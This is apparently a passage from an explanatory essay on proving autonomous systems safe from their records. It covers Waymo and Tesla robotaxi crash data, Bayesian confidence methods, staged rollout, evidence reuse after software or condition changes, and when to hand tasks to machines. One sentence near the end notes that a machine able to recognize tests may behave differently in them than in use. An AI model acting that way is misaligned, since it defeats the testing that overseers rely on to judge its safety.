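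Waymo's cars have been in at least two fatal crashes. Humanoid Liability's *Waymo 2025 Incident Tracker* reports that on January 19, 2025, a Tesla traveling at about 95 mph hit several vehicles stopped at a San Francisco intersection, including an empty Waymo waiting at a red light. One person died, and police arrested the Tesla's driver. The second crash happened in Tempe, Arizona, that September. According to Waymo's report to the regulator, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, the Waymo was slowing to turn right and yielding to a pedestrian when a motorcycle ran into its rear left corner. Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe Arizona* (2025) adds that another vehicle then hit the fallen rider and drove off. There can't have been many other fatal crashes by June 2026, because Waymo counts only about three crashes in which anyone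 was seriously injured or killed.

Neither account suggests that the Waymo caused the crash, and whether to count such crashes depends on what the human baseline measures. If only deaths that the car caused count, the two crashes are excluded, and Waymo may have zero deaths against an expected three. An average fleet would do that well about 5% of the time. But the expected number should then be somewhat below three, because drivers don't cause every road death, and that makes a zero less impressive.

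If we count every fatal crash involving a Waymo, the right baseline is again the rate of crashed vehicles, which is higher than 1.10. Assuming 1.5 vehicles per fatal crash, average drivers would have been in about 4.5 such crashes over Waymo's mileage, with about a 17% chance of two or fewer. By either count, Waymo's record looks better than average, but the difference could be due to chance. Waymo itself says it has not driven enough for a statistically significant result on deaths.

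The table gives the distance at which various numbers of deaths would become convincing, using the 2025 rate and counting each death once.

| Deaths in the fleet's record | Deaths expected from human drivers | Miles needed (millions) | Observed reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 272 | 100% |
| 1 | 4.7 | 431 | 79% |
| 2 | 6.3 | 572 | 68% |
| 3 | 7.8 | 705 | 61% |
| 5 | 10.5 | 956 | 52% |
| 10 | 17.0 | 1,542 | 41% |

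With two deaths on its record, a fleet would need 572 million miles, about 300 million more than Waymo had driven by June 2026. Waymo says it drives millions of miles a week. If the figure is 4 million, which is only a guess, the remaining miles would take about a year and a half, but another death would increase the number required. When Waymo was giving 50,000 rides a week, Koopman estimated in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that it would need perhaps 20 years without a death to show that it was no worse than the average American driver. The two estimates differ mostly because the fleet has grown.

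The baseline also changes. At the 2024 rate of 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles, a clean record would have needed only 252 million miles. Kalra and Paddock note that the rate was 1.73 in 1994 and that much of the decline since then came from better-designed vehicles. They add that the death rate per mile on motorcycles is about 20 times the overall rate, so leaving motorcycles out would lower the baseline and lengthen the test. A national rate is also only a rough guide for city robotaxis.

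### Why injuries settle the question sooner

The strength of a safety record as proof depends mainly on how many harmful events people would have had over the same distance, so testing for common harms takes fewer miles than testing for rare ones. Kalra and Paddock use a baseline of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, about 70 times the death rate, so the distances required are about 70 times shorter for injuries than for deaths. A fleet with no injuries could be shown to match human drivers after 3.9 million miles. Proving a 20% improvement in the injury rate, with an 80% chance of success, takes 161 million miles, compared with 11 billion for the death rate.

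Waymo's cars have been in about 180 injury crashes where average drivers would have had about 1,020. Chance would rarely move a count of 1,020 by more than about 60. Based on the company's own baselines, an advantage that large would probably have become clear within about 2 million miles for injuries of any kind and 30 million for serious ones, but would probably take more than 500 million miles to become clear for deaths.

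A fall in injuries does not show that deaths have fallen as much. A machine might avoid most ordinary crashes but still fail badly in a few unusual situations, which would make its injury record look better than its death record. Waymo combines deaths with serious injuries partly because a system that caused few serious injuries but many deaths would otherwise look safe. The combined category is still a weak test of deaths alone, because nearly all of the 58 crashes expected in it would be nonfatal.

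Waymo's two fatal crashes are some evidence that its 95% reduction in serious crashes doesn't apply equally to fatal ones. If it did, Waymo's cars would be expected to have been in about 0.2 fatal crashes, and the chance of two or more would be only about 2%. The likely explanation is that other drivers caused both crashes, and a driverless car has less control over those than over crashes it would cause itself. Waymo's data fit this explanation. Compared with average drivers, its cars have had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes.

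### Adding what engineers already believe

The rule of three leaves out what engineers learned about the car before it started driving, from simulations, closed-course tests and checks on parts of its design. Bayesian inference combines that knowledge with the record. It starts from a prior, a set of probabilities for how dangerous the car might be, and updates them as miles accumulate. But a complete prior assigns a probability to every possible death rate. No one can justify that much detail, and when the record contains few deaths or none, the details can determine the answer.

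Conservative Bayesian inference asks for much less. Engineers state only one or two beliefs that they can defend, and the method finds the most pessimistic conclusion consistent with those beliefs and the record. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, applied it to RAND's question, using four inputs:

- the claim to test, which is that the car kills no more often than human drivers, at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles;
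- an engineering goal, here a rate 100 times lower than that;
- the confidence, before any road testing, that the car meets the goal, here 90%;
- a floor that no car could beat, here one death per million billion miles, because tires and engines fail however good the software is.

Many priors fit these inputs. With a clean record, the worst of them puts the whole 90% exactly at the goal and the other 10% just above the human rate. A car that meets the goal then has no margin to spare, and a car that is worse than human drivers is as hard as possible to detect from its record.

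With only two possibilities left, 90% confidence that the car is good means odds of 9 to 1, and 95% means 19 to 1. To raise confidence from 90% to 95%, the record has to multiply the odds by about 2.1. A good car has a 99% chance of driving 69 million miles without a death, and a bad one has a 47% chance. The first chance is about 2.1 times the second, so 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of RAND's figure, are enough.

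The reduction in required miles comes from the prior, which is how confident someone was before the test that the car met the safety goal. A car as deadly as the average driver would pass a 69-million-mile test nearly half the time, so a pass is weak evidence on its own. Someone who started with only 10% confidence would need 476 million miles. Starting from roughly even odds, they would need about 275 million, as with RAND's method, and someone already 95% sure would need none.

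A death also raises the required mileage far more under this method. With 90% prior confidence and the other inputs unchanged, one death raises the requirement in Zhao and colleagues' formula from 69 million to about 1.6 billion miles. The belief that a car is at least 100 times safer than people is consistent with a car that almost never kills. A death would be very unlikely with such a car, so on the most pessimistic reading it counts heavily against the belief. How heavily it counts depends on the floor set for the car's death rate. If that rate were exactly at the goal of one-hundredth the human rate, one death would raise the requirement to about 500 million miles.

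Zhao and colleagues suggest that 90% confidence in a hundredfold improvement could come from backup systems that do not use machine learning and have a simple job, such as bringing the car to a safe stop, so that engineers can verify them by established methods. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, are more doubtful about cars on public roads. They argue that dangers in traffic can be hard to detect and escape, and that nobody can measure how well a backup works independently of the particular car it protects. They also point out that experts have badly misjudged carefully built systems. The early Space Shuttle software had a 1-in-67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system was certain to destroy the rocket.

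A simulation study by Waymo could support a prior. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated Waymo's software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. That is impressive, but a hundredfold improvement would require avoiding 99% of such deaths in both roles. The study also can't measure how often the software would cause new kinds of crashes, because it reconstructed only crashes that human drivers had.

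### Expanding in stages

RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) observes that it might be impossible to gauge driverless cars' safety accurately until a great many are on the road. Companies therefore start with small deployments and expand them while things go well. Bishop and colleagues worked out how much expansion a clean record justifies.

They do this by asking about a limited period of future operation instead of the long run. It may be impossible to establish whether the car's long-run accident rate is below some tiny number, but a regulator deciding whether to permit another year of operation mainly needs to know the chance of an accident in that year. They define the confidence horizon as the amount of future operation for which a past record supports a stated confidence that no accident will occur. Only accidents caused by the design of the self-driving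 system count, not those caused by a burst tire or another driver's recklessness.

The method needs a single prior belief, the probability that the design has no dangerous fault, which we'll suppose is 92%. If a fault does exist, the most worrying kind is moderately rare, because a common fault would already have caused an accident and a very rare one probably won't cause any soon. If the period ahead is five times as long as the past record, the worst possible fault has a 69% chance of having caused no accident so far and an 84% chance of causing one in that period.

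The clean record then raises the probability of a fault-free design from 92% to 94.3%, leaving a 5.7% chance of a fault. Multiplying 5.7% by 84% gives a 4.8% chance of an accident over five times the past operation. A prior of 92% therefore supports just over 95% confidence that there will be no accidents in that period.

That is five times the operation, which means five times the calendar time only if the fleet stays the same size. A fixed fleet that has run for two months without an accident can run for another ten. If a factory adds vehicles at a steady rate, the fleet's total operation grows with the square of the time elapsed. Past and future operation together are six times the past operation, a total the fleet reaches after √6, or about 2.45, times the time elapsed so far. After one year, the record therefore supports about another 1.45 years.

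| Future operation, as a multiple of past operation | Future time, as a multiple of elapsed time, if the fleet grows steadily | Prior needed for 95% confidence | Prior needed for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.05 | 95% | 99% |
| 10 | 2.32 | 93% | 99% |
| 5 | 1.45 | 92% | 98% |
| 1 | 0.41 | 82% | 96% |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 50% | 86% |
| 0.04 | 0.02 | 7% | 53% |

Bishop and colleagues calculated the priors in the table. To be 95% confident about a future 100 times as long as the past, someone has to be almost 95% confident before seeing the record, which adds almost nothing. If the future is only one-fifth as long as the past, a prior of 50% is enough, because the record provides most of the assurance. A company that wants to justify an expansion by evidence rather than prior belief therefore has to expand in small steps.

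How fast the fleet grows also matters. Bishop and colleagues imagine five vehicles, such as might work in a mine or factory, running for two years without an accident. At a prior of 92%, those 120 vehicle-months support 600 more, enough for the five vehicles to run for ten years. If the manufacturer then adds ten vehicles a month, the fleet will use up the 600 in about ten months. Adding only three a month for the first year keeps the supported period from falling below 15.4 months. At every stage, further operation without accidents extends that period.

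The method is harder to apply to cars on public roads, because nobody expects their software to be free of faults, but it works as an approximation during early testing. Suppose a company is 80% confident that its car has no more than one accident per 100 million kilometers, and wants 90% confidence that there will be no accidents during the tests. Those figures justify three times as much further driving as the cars have already done without an accident. One car could run for a month, then three cars for a month, then nine. Their 13 vehicle-months would justify 39 more, or 4.3 months for the nine cars. The approximation holds for about the first million kilometers, while the permitted accident rate adds only about 1% to the risk. Beyond that, the company needs further evidence from simulation or verification, because no amount of accident-free driving lets the method show that the car is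 safer than the rate the company first assumed.

All these calculations assume that the chance of failure stays constant, so neither the vehicle nor its operating conditions can change in a way that adds risk. A safe record in summer therefore does not support a forecast for winter, and each software update makes it uncertain how much of the old record still counts. The calculations also treat trips as independent, which Bishop and colleagues consider acceptable when accidents are rare.

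A single accident caused by the design would reduce the confidence horizon to zero, because it would prove that the design has a fault. This is sensible early on, because if a car should have one serious accident in 100 million kilometers, an accident in the first 100,000 is cause for alarm. Later it becomes too strict, since even a car that meets its target has a 10% chance of an accident within the first 10 million kilometers and a 50% chance within the first 70 million. An accident at that stage might be bad luck in a good car or the first sign of a bad one, and Bishop and colleagues leave this case to future work. Ordinary statistical methods can distinguish the two only once a fleet has had many accidents.

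## How much of a record still holds when conditions, software or supervision change?

A safety record describes one version of a machine in one mix of conditions, with a certain amount of human help. If any of these changes, the record may still provide some evidence, but usually much less than its size suggests. In one worked example, 1,000 failure-free tests under the old conditions replaced only about 120 tests under the new ones. When both the machine and the field are different, no failure rate carries over.

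### An overall crash rate is a weighted average

A car's overall crash rate is the sum of its rates in different conditions, each multiplied by the share of its miles that it drives there. With only two kinds of road, the formula is:

overall rate = (share of easy miles × rate on easy roads) + (share of hard miles × rate on hard roads)

Suppose a machine has 0.5 crashes per million miles on easy roads and 12 on hard ones, while people have 2 and 8.

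| | Easy roads | Hard roads | Overall, 90% easy miles | Overall, 60% easy miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine's crashes per million miles | 0.5 | 12 | 1.65 | 5.1 |
| People's crashes per million miles | 2 | 8 | 2.6 | 4.4 |
| Machine compared with people | 75% fewer | 50% more | 37% fewer | 16% more |

How well the machine and the people drive stays the same across the last two columns, and only the mix of roads differs. The machine and the people have equal overall rates when about 73% of the miles are easy, so a company that expanded from an easy city to a harder one could lose its whole advantage without any fault appearing in its software.

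A worse error is to compare a machine with people who drive a different mix of roads. If the machine drives 90% of its miles on easy roads and people drive only 60% of their miles on them, the machine seems to crash 62% less often (1.65 against 4.4), even though it is more dangerous than people on hard roads.

Analysts can avoid both errors by keeping a separate rate for each condition and recalculating the total for the new mix. But they usually have the least data on the conditions that matter most. In a million miles, 90% of them easy, the machine would drive only 100,000 hard miles and crash there about once on average, with a 30% chance of no crashes at all. By the rule of three, 100,000 miles without a crash is consistent with any rate up to 30 crashes per million miles, nearly four times the human rate on those roads. If the machine has never driven in snow, analysts have no snow rate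 to include in the new total.

Observed safety margins vary by place. The IIHS study found that Waymo's advantage over human drivers was about twice as large in Phoenix as in San Francisco. Archer (2026) reports in *Robotaxis in Phoenix have the lowest crash rate among major US cities* that a newer study also finds the widest gap in Phoenix.

### How accident-free driving can worsen a forecast

The calculations in the previous section assume that a car has a single accident rate and that every mile is equally informative about it. Popov (2025) argues in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic* that this can make forecasts too optimistic. Popov instead proposes estimating the accident rate in each operating condition and how often the car will meet that condition, then updating both estimates with new driving data.

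In an invented example, five cars each drive 100 miles without an accident. The assumed accident rates are far higher than any real robotaxi's, so the effect is visible after only 500 miles.

| Condition | Expected accidents per 1,000 miles, before | After | Expected share of miles, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.6 | 4.7 | 10% | 22.8% |
| 2 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 10% | 22.2% |
| 3 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 40% | 24.8% |
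| 4 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 30% | 17.7% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 10% | 12.5% |

After the accident-free test, the cars' estimated accident rate is lower in every condition. But the overall forecast, which weights each rate by that condition's expected share of miles, rises from 2.29 to 2.45 accidents per 1,000 miles. It rises because the cars drove more than expected in condition 1, the most dangerous, which increased that condition's expected share. If the expected shares had stayed the same, the forecast would have fallen to 1.95.

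Popov also calculated how confident an assessor should be that the overall rate is no higher than 2 per 1,000 miles. Before the test, it was 41%. Treating all miles alike raises this confidence to 56%, and conservative Bayesian inference, which also uses a single rate, raises it to 54%. Popov's method lowers it to 36%. Conservative inference guarantees the most pessimistic answer only among single-rate models, so it offers no protection if conditions differ and their mix shifts.

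The fall to 36%, however, assumes that the test roads reflect where customers will go. Popov's starting beliefs about the mix carry as much weight as 100 miles of driving, so the 500 test miles outweigh them five to one. That weighting is reasonable if customers chose where the cars drove. If engineers chose hard roads, the test gives little evidence of where customers will go, and the engineers should keep the old mix and accept the lower forecast. It is more dangerous for a company to test mostly on easy roads and then open a service on hard ones, because its forecast would be too low and a method with a single rate could not reveal the error.

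Popov also assumes that driving in one condition provides no evidence about safety in the others. This is too strict, because the same fault, in the braking software for instance, could cause accidents on both highways and city streets. But using a single rate errs in the opposite direction, in effect counting each mile as if the car had driven it in every condition at once. The right estimate must lie between the two, and Popov leaves the method for finding it to later work. Popov accepts that the average mix of conditions may be fairly stable for a large, established fleet, so the argument applies most strongly to new services and to moves into new places. With separate estimates, a company entering a new city needs extra testing only in the conditions that will be common there and for which it has little evidence.

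### Reusing a record in new conditions

Engineers who take a car into new conditions tend either to count its whole record or to discard it, according to Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*. Their method counts part of it. In their example, a car has driven through autumn and winter in one city and will now drive there in spring and summer. They measure exposure in scenarios, each of which is a traffic situation that unfolds over a short time, and they use the following inputs:

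- the target, which is no more than one failure per 1,000 scenarios in summer;
- 80% confidence, for each season separately, that the car fails no more than once in 10,000 scenarios;
- 90% confidence in a no-worse-than claim, that the car fails no more often in summer than in winter;
- up to 1,000 winter scenarios and 500 summer scenarios, all without a failure.

The method is a form of conservative Bayesian inference, so it gives the lowest confidence in the summer target consistent with these inputs. With 200 failure-free summer scenarios and no winter record, that confidence is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to about 89.9%. The 1,000 winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones, or roughly eight winter scenarios for each summer one.

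More winter driving adds less and less, because it bears on summer only through the no-worse-than claim. Even if the engineers became certain that the car was safe in winter, they would still think there was a 10% chance that it was worse in summer, and no amount of winter driving can reduce that doubt. An earlier paper with the same lead author, Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, derived the limit that confidence approaches as the old record grows without end:

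confidence = φ(1 − ε)^n / [φ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − φ)(1 − p)^n]

Here φ is the confidence in the no-worse-than claim, ε is the low failure rate the engineers believe the car achieves, p is the target rate, and n is the number of failure-free scenarios in the new conditions. With no summer driving, n is zero and the limit is φ, or 90%. By this formula, the engineers in the summer example would need about 1,730 summer scenarios to reach 95% confidence with no winter record and about 830 with an unlimited one, so even an unlimited winter record saves them only about 900 summer scenarios.

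This limit requires a strong form of the no-worse-than claim, that there is a 90% chance the new conditions are no worse *however safe the car is in the old ones*. The weaker form states only a 90% chance overall, so the other 10% can be assigned to the possibility that the car is almost perfect in winter but misses its target in summer. A long clean winter record makes near-perfection in winter more believable, which also makes this possibility more probable. In a 2022 example, confidence in the new situation peaked after about 500 million failure-free trips in the old one and then began to fall. The 2026 method uses the weaker form, so its confidence should eventually fall too, although its example stops at 1,000 winter scenarios, where confidence has only leveled off.

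The 90% confidence that the car will do no worse in summer than in winter is the input that most needs defending. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao support it by noting that difficult scenarios, such as rain in the dark, make up 14% of the winter mix and 9% of the summer mix. That is a good reason if the car fails most in those scenarios, but if it has more trouble with cyclists, and summer brings more of them, summer could be worse. They also give no calculation that leads from fewer difficult scenarios to 90% confidence, so the figure is a judgment. And their example moves the car from harder conditions to easier ones, while robotaxi companies have mostly done the opposite, starting in places like Phoenix. An engineer who took a car from there to San Francisco would have little reason to be 90% confident that the new city was no worse.

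Regulators and standards bodies already rely on similar claims. Transport safety rules in some countries require a new system to be "globally at least equivalent" to the old one. The US Food and Drug Administration asks whether a device is "substantially equivalent" to an existing one, and engineering standards for cars and industrial equipment allow arguments that a component is "proven in use". Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues point out that none of these rules specifies how much weight to give the old evidence as new evidence arrives.

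### Software updates

The summer example assumes that the car itself stays the same. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao leave software updates to future work, but driverless cars receive them often. Because the usual calculations assume a constant failure rate, each update should in principle reset the record to zero.

If companies followed this rule strictly, they could show little about rare harms. A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week and gets new software every month would drive about 17 million miles on each version. By the estimates in the previous section, that is enough to show a large reduction in injury crashes but not in serious ones. It is about 6% of the distance a version would have to drive without a death to show that it was no deadlier than human drivers. Anyone who claims that a frequently updated fleet causes fewer deaths than human drivers is therefore assuming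 that the record of earlier versions is still some evidence about the current one.

How much a safety record counts after an update depends on the kind of update. Suppose engineers add an independent monitor that can only stop the car when it detects danger. If stopping is always safe, the new version can fail only in situations where the old one would also have failed. This supports the strong form of the no-worse-than claim, although the design or the analysis could still contain mistakes. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues contrast this with replacing the system with one built using better methods. Such replacements may usually be safer, but that general tendency supports only the weaker form of the claim. Retraining a neural network is more like replacing the system than adding a monitor, since it can change the car's behavior in situations the engineers did not mean to affect. If an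 update is meant only to make the cars quicker or smoother, the company has no particular reason to expect fewer crashes.

High confidence that an update makes a fleet safer doesn't guarantee that it lowers the expected number of crashes. Suppose a repair removes a fault behind 10% of a fleet's crashes, but has a 5% chance of introducing a new fault that triples the original crash rate. The engineers can be 95% confident that the new version is safer, yet its expected crash rate is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 3, or 1.005 times the old one, which is slightly higher than before. Re-running old crashes in simulation would confirm that the repair works but might never trigger the new fault. A company can limit the damage by installing the update on a few cars first, because a threefold increase in common kinds of crash would soon show up.

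### Supervised records

A supervised record is collected while a person watches the machine and can correct it. Its crash rate is roughly the rate at which the machine makes dangerous errors multiplied by the share of those errors that the person fails to correct. Machines with different error rates can therefore produce the same record.

A car that makes a dangerous error every 50,000 miles, with a driver who corrects 99% of them, will crash once every 5 million miles. A second car that makes such an error every 500,000 miles, with a driver who has grown bored and corrects only 90%, will crash equally often. Without their drivers, the first car would crash 100 times as often and the second 10 times as often, but their crash records would not show this difference. To find it, the company would have to log every intervention and work out, usually by simulation, what would have happened if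 the driver had done nothing.

A supervisor can also make a record worse by taking over needlessly and causing a crash that the machine would have avoided. Emanuel and his co-authors argue that physicians similarly worsen results when they correct medical AI. If they are right, the supervised record in medicine understates how well the software would do alone. Each field needs evidence beyond the supervised record to determine whether that record overstates or understates the machine's performance alone.

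Tesla is a useful test case because it has both kinds of record. Its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) system steers, brakes and changes lanes while the driver watches the road. Tesla's product page, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, advertises seven times fewer collisions but also warns that the system does not make the car autonomous. According to company figures for the United States and Canada, reported in Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*, cars using the system had 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion miles, or one every 5.3 million miles.

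The system's safety advantage shrinks when it is compared with more similar cars. Tesla's *Article 39*, a collection of safety data the company assembled to win approval in Europe, compares the system with manually driven Teslas. With the system, major collisions were 71% to 90% less common than in Teslas without active safety features, depending on the type of road. They were 40% to 69% less common than in Teslas with those features, and the difference was smallest on local streets. Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, notes that the "US average" in Tesla's public comparison describes cars more than 12 years old, and concludes that none of the company's headline claims holds up under scrutiny.

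The European document discloses more of the figures' limitations than the product page does. It separates the figures by road type, which deals with part of the weighting problem, but acknowledges that they do not control for weather, traffic, time of day or maneuver difficulty. Drivers choose when to switch the system on. If they tend to take the wheel in heavy rain, those miles move from the system's record to the manual record that Tesla compares it with, which distorts both sides of the comparison. The document also attributes the low collision rates partly to drivers' ability to take over and to the camera that checks whether they are paying attention. It says that judging the system only by how well it drives would be a "fundamental mischaracterization" of its design.

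Tesla's record of person and machine together is the right kind of evidence for the approval it wants in Europe, because European owners would also have to supervise the car, although the record comes mostly from North American roads. It is poor evidence for a robotaxi with nobody at the wheel, since Tesla itself says some of the safety came from the driver.

### Tesla's driverless record

Tesla began removing the safety monitors from its robotaxis on January 22, 2026. In July it claimed more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). The total reached a million miles by early September, according to Dow (2026), *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*.

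In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, Motorhead (2026), a critic of Tesla, uses the company's crash reports to federal regulators to count 24 driverless crashes in nearly 2 million miles through September, or about 12 per million miles. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 reported crashes over the 50 million miles in the IIHS study, or about 7 per million, even with trivial contacts included. The comparison is rough because the cities differ and nobody has screened Tesla's reports as the IIHS researchers screened Waymo's. Still, Tesla had already reported several crashes by the time of the "zero notable incidents" claim, which suggests that the claim depended heavily on the word "notable".

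In May, June and July the cars had three crashes each month. They then had nine in August and six in September, which Motorhead describes as a surge, but the fleet was also growing quickly. Going by Tesla's announced totals, about 18 of the crashes happened in the first million miles and 6 in the second, so the crash rate per mile seems to have fallen. With so few crashes, some of that fall may be luck. The same calculation can't be made for the period before January, because there is no matching mileage figure for the 19 crashes that happened with monitors aboard. Even with that figure, a before-and-after comparison would be hard to interpret, since Tesla changed its software and added cities between the two periods.

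Tesla published its first safety report on the driverless service on October 22. According to DoNews' *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (2026), a brief item from a Chinese technology outlet, the fleet had driven 4.99 million kilometers (3.1 million miles) by October 18 without an injury or an airbag deployment. Tesla estimated that human drivers would have had nine injury crashes and four airbag deployments over the same distance. If the cars had injury crashes at that rate, the chance of having none would be about 1 in 8,000.

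The claim of no injuries conflicts with the federal reports, in which Motorhead found a driverless crash that put someone in the hospital. Counting that crash makes the result less certain. Tesla's baseline comes to about 2.9 injury crashes per million miles, roughly twice the average human rate in the IIHS study. At the IIHS rate, human drivers would have had between four and five injury crashes over the same distance, and an equally dangerous fleet would have one or none about 6% of the time. Tesla's driverless cars may well injure people less often than human drivers, but this record is not yet strong evidence of it.

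Tesla's record of no major collisions in 3.1 million driverless miles is weak evidence that the cars are as safe alone as they were with a person watching. At the supervised rate of one major collision per 5.3 million miles, Tesla would expect only 0.6 in that distance, so a clean record is unsurprising. By the rule of three, the record is also consistent with a driverless rate as high as one per million miles, about five times the supervised rate. The supervised miles also include highways, where the risks differ from those on the city streets that robotaxis use.

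People still sometimes drive these cars remotely. Motorhead found five crash reports in which a remote operator was driving the robotaxi, three of them since the monitors left. In four of the five, the car had stopped or could not continue by itself before the operator took control. Tesla reported its automated system as engaged in all five. More than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox, a robotaxi company that Amazon owns, contain no case of a remote operator driving. Remote operators spare the software some difficult situations, but they can also add collisions to the record that the software did not cause. The "driverless" record therefore describes a person and a machine working together, though the person now works less often and from farther away.

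On December 2, Tesla announced 10 million autonomous robotaxi miles. Kothari writes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that it was unclear whether these included supervised miles. If all of them were driverless, the fleet drove nearly 7 million of them in about six weeks, more than twice its driverless total up to mid-October. If some were supervised, dividing driverless crashes by 10 million miles would make the driverless crash rate look lower than it is.

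### A different machine in a different field

The methods described so far all need a link between the old record and the new situation. Reweighting needs conditions that appear in both, and reusing a winter record in summer needs a defensible belief that summer is no worse. Neither link exists between a driverless car and a system that prescribes drugs. Roads and patients have no conditions in common, and it is unclear what it would mean for wrong doses per thousand prescriptions to be "no worse" than crashes per million miles. Even with a common scale, such as deaths per hour of operation, there would be no reason to expect the two rates to be related. In the formula for the limit, confidence in the new setting starts from the no-worse-than claim, so a record that doesn't support that claim adds no confidence.

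Fields that use the same underlying software are a partial exception. If a company builds a customer-service agent and a medical assistant on the same language model, a fault in the first is a reason to check for it in the second. But it doesn't show how often the second will cause harm, because the users, the tasks and the consequences of a mistake all differ.

What can carry over is knowledge about how to collect evidence:

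- **Dividing tests by operating conditions.** Carmakers began specifying the conditions in which an automated system should work. Aviation adopted the practice, and other fields are following, according to Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*. Their own method derives the boundary from past data, counting a new situation as inside if it lies close enough to ones already recorded, and they tried it on an aviation problem.
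- **Staged rollout.** The calculations that tell a robotaxi company how fast to expand use no facts about driving. A hospital could use them to decide how many clinics should receive a new system next, after replacing the prior beliefs with its own and checking whether failures there are independent of one another.
- **Incident reporting.** American experience with driverless cars shows what a reporting rule should ask for. Crash reports are much more useful with the mileage, the software version and a clear statement of who or what was in control.

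Each of these still needs local facts. An aircraft's operating conditions include altitude and landing speed, which don't apply to a prescription system. Christensen and colleagues also define when two sets of operating conditions count as similar, but their definition deliberately ignores how often each outcome occurs and how dangerous it is. Two settings could therefore count as similar and still have very different accident rates. Testing methods also rely on a system behaving the same way in a test as in use, which is doubtful for a machine that can recognize tests.

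Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues suggest that engineers base their confidence that a change has made a system no worse on how often past changes "verified to be safer" turned out to do harm. This rate may transfer a little between fields. It reflects engineers and their methods of checking, so a field with little history of its own might borrow it from one that has kept good records. It would help a hospital decide how far to trust a vendor's assurance that an update is safe.

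## How should the cost of failure change the threshold?

How often a machine may fail depends on how much harm its failures do. If each failure does a hundred times as much harm as a person's, and using the machine saves nothing, the machine must fail less than a hundredth as often as people do for the handover to reduce expected harm. Showing that it does takes about a hundred times as many trials. But expected harm is an average, so it can be low even when every car shares a fault, some damage can't be undone, or harm has moved from passengers to pedestrians.

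### The delegation rule

Handing over a task lowers the total expected cost if

machine failure rate × machine failure cost < human failure rate × human failure cost + saving per task

The saving might be wages or time. The human failure rate times the human failure cost is the expected human loss, which is what people's failures now cost per task on average. Rearranging gives a limit on how often the machine may fail compared with people:

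highest acceptable ratio = (human failure cost / machine failure cost) × (1 + saving / expected human loss)

The highest acceptable failure rate falls as the machine's failures become more serious, and it rises if the machine would prevent much of the harm people cause now.

Three invented cases show how much the threshold can vary. In each, people fail once in 1,000 tasks. In the first, human and machine failures cost the same and the machine saves nothing, so the ratio is 1 and the machine may fail as often as people do. In the second, a human failure costs 10,000, a machine failure costs 20,000 and the machine saves 5 per task. The expected human loss is 10 per task, so the ratio is (10,000/20,000) × (15/10), or 0.75. In the third, a machine failure costs 100 times as much as a human one and the machine saves nothing, so the ratio is 0.01.

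The number of failure-free trials needed depends on the prior. A simple prior treats every failure rate between 0 and 100% as equally likely before testing. After n trials without a failure, the expected failure rate is then 1/(n + 2), and the probability that the true rate is below a limit t is 1 − (1 − t)^(n+1). A more favorable prior starts with 90% confidence that the machine fails a hundred times less often than the limit allows, and is used with conservative Bayesian inference, as in the road-testing example.

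| Case | Highest acceptable ratio | Highest acceptable machine failure rate | Trials until the expected rate is low enough, simple prior | Trials for 95% confidence, simple prior | Trials for 95% confidence, favorable prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal costs, no saving | 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 750 |
| Machine failure twice as costly, some saving | 0.75 | 1 in 1,333 | 1,300 | 4,000 | 1,000 |
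| Machine failure 100 times as costly, no saving | 0.01 | 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 | 300,000 | 75,000 |

The delegation rule concerns averages, so it strictly requires only that the expected failure rate be low enough. Also requiring 95% confidence triples the number of trials needed. This extra caution is more valuable when a mistaken handover would be hard to reverse than when the operator could quickly withdraw the machine.

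The saving term can produce results that few people would accept. Suppose that preventing a death is worth $10 million. At 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers cause an expected loss of 11 cents a mile. If a robotaxi saves 50 cents a mile by not needing a driver, the rule would allow a car that kills five and a half times as often as people do. Positive risk balance leaves out the saving, which amounts to a judgment that cheaper rides do not justify extra deaths, particularly as the people who die may not be the ones who save money.

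The rule also requires a number for how bad each kind of failure is. Aviation uses a coarser scale of a few severity classes, each with its own permitted failure rate.

### Referring single cases to a person

A machine that has passed the handover threshold can still refer some cases to a person. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out when a pattern-recognition program should decline to answer. If the program has a probability p of being wrong and an error costs L, answering costs p × L on average. If referring the case to a person costs r, the program should refer it whenever p is greater than r/L. For example, if a referral costs $10 and an error costs $1,000, the program should refer any case where its chance of error exceeds 1%. If an error costs $100,000, the limit drops to 0.01%.

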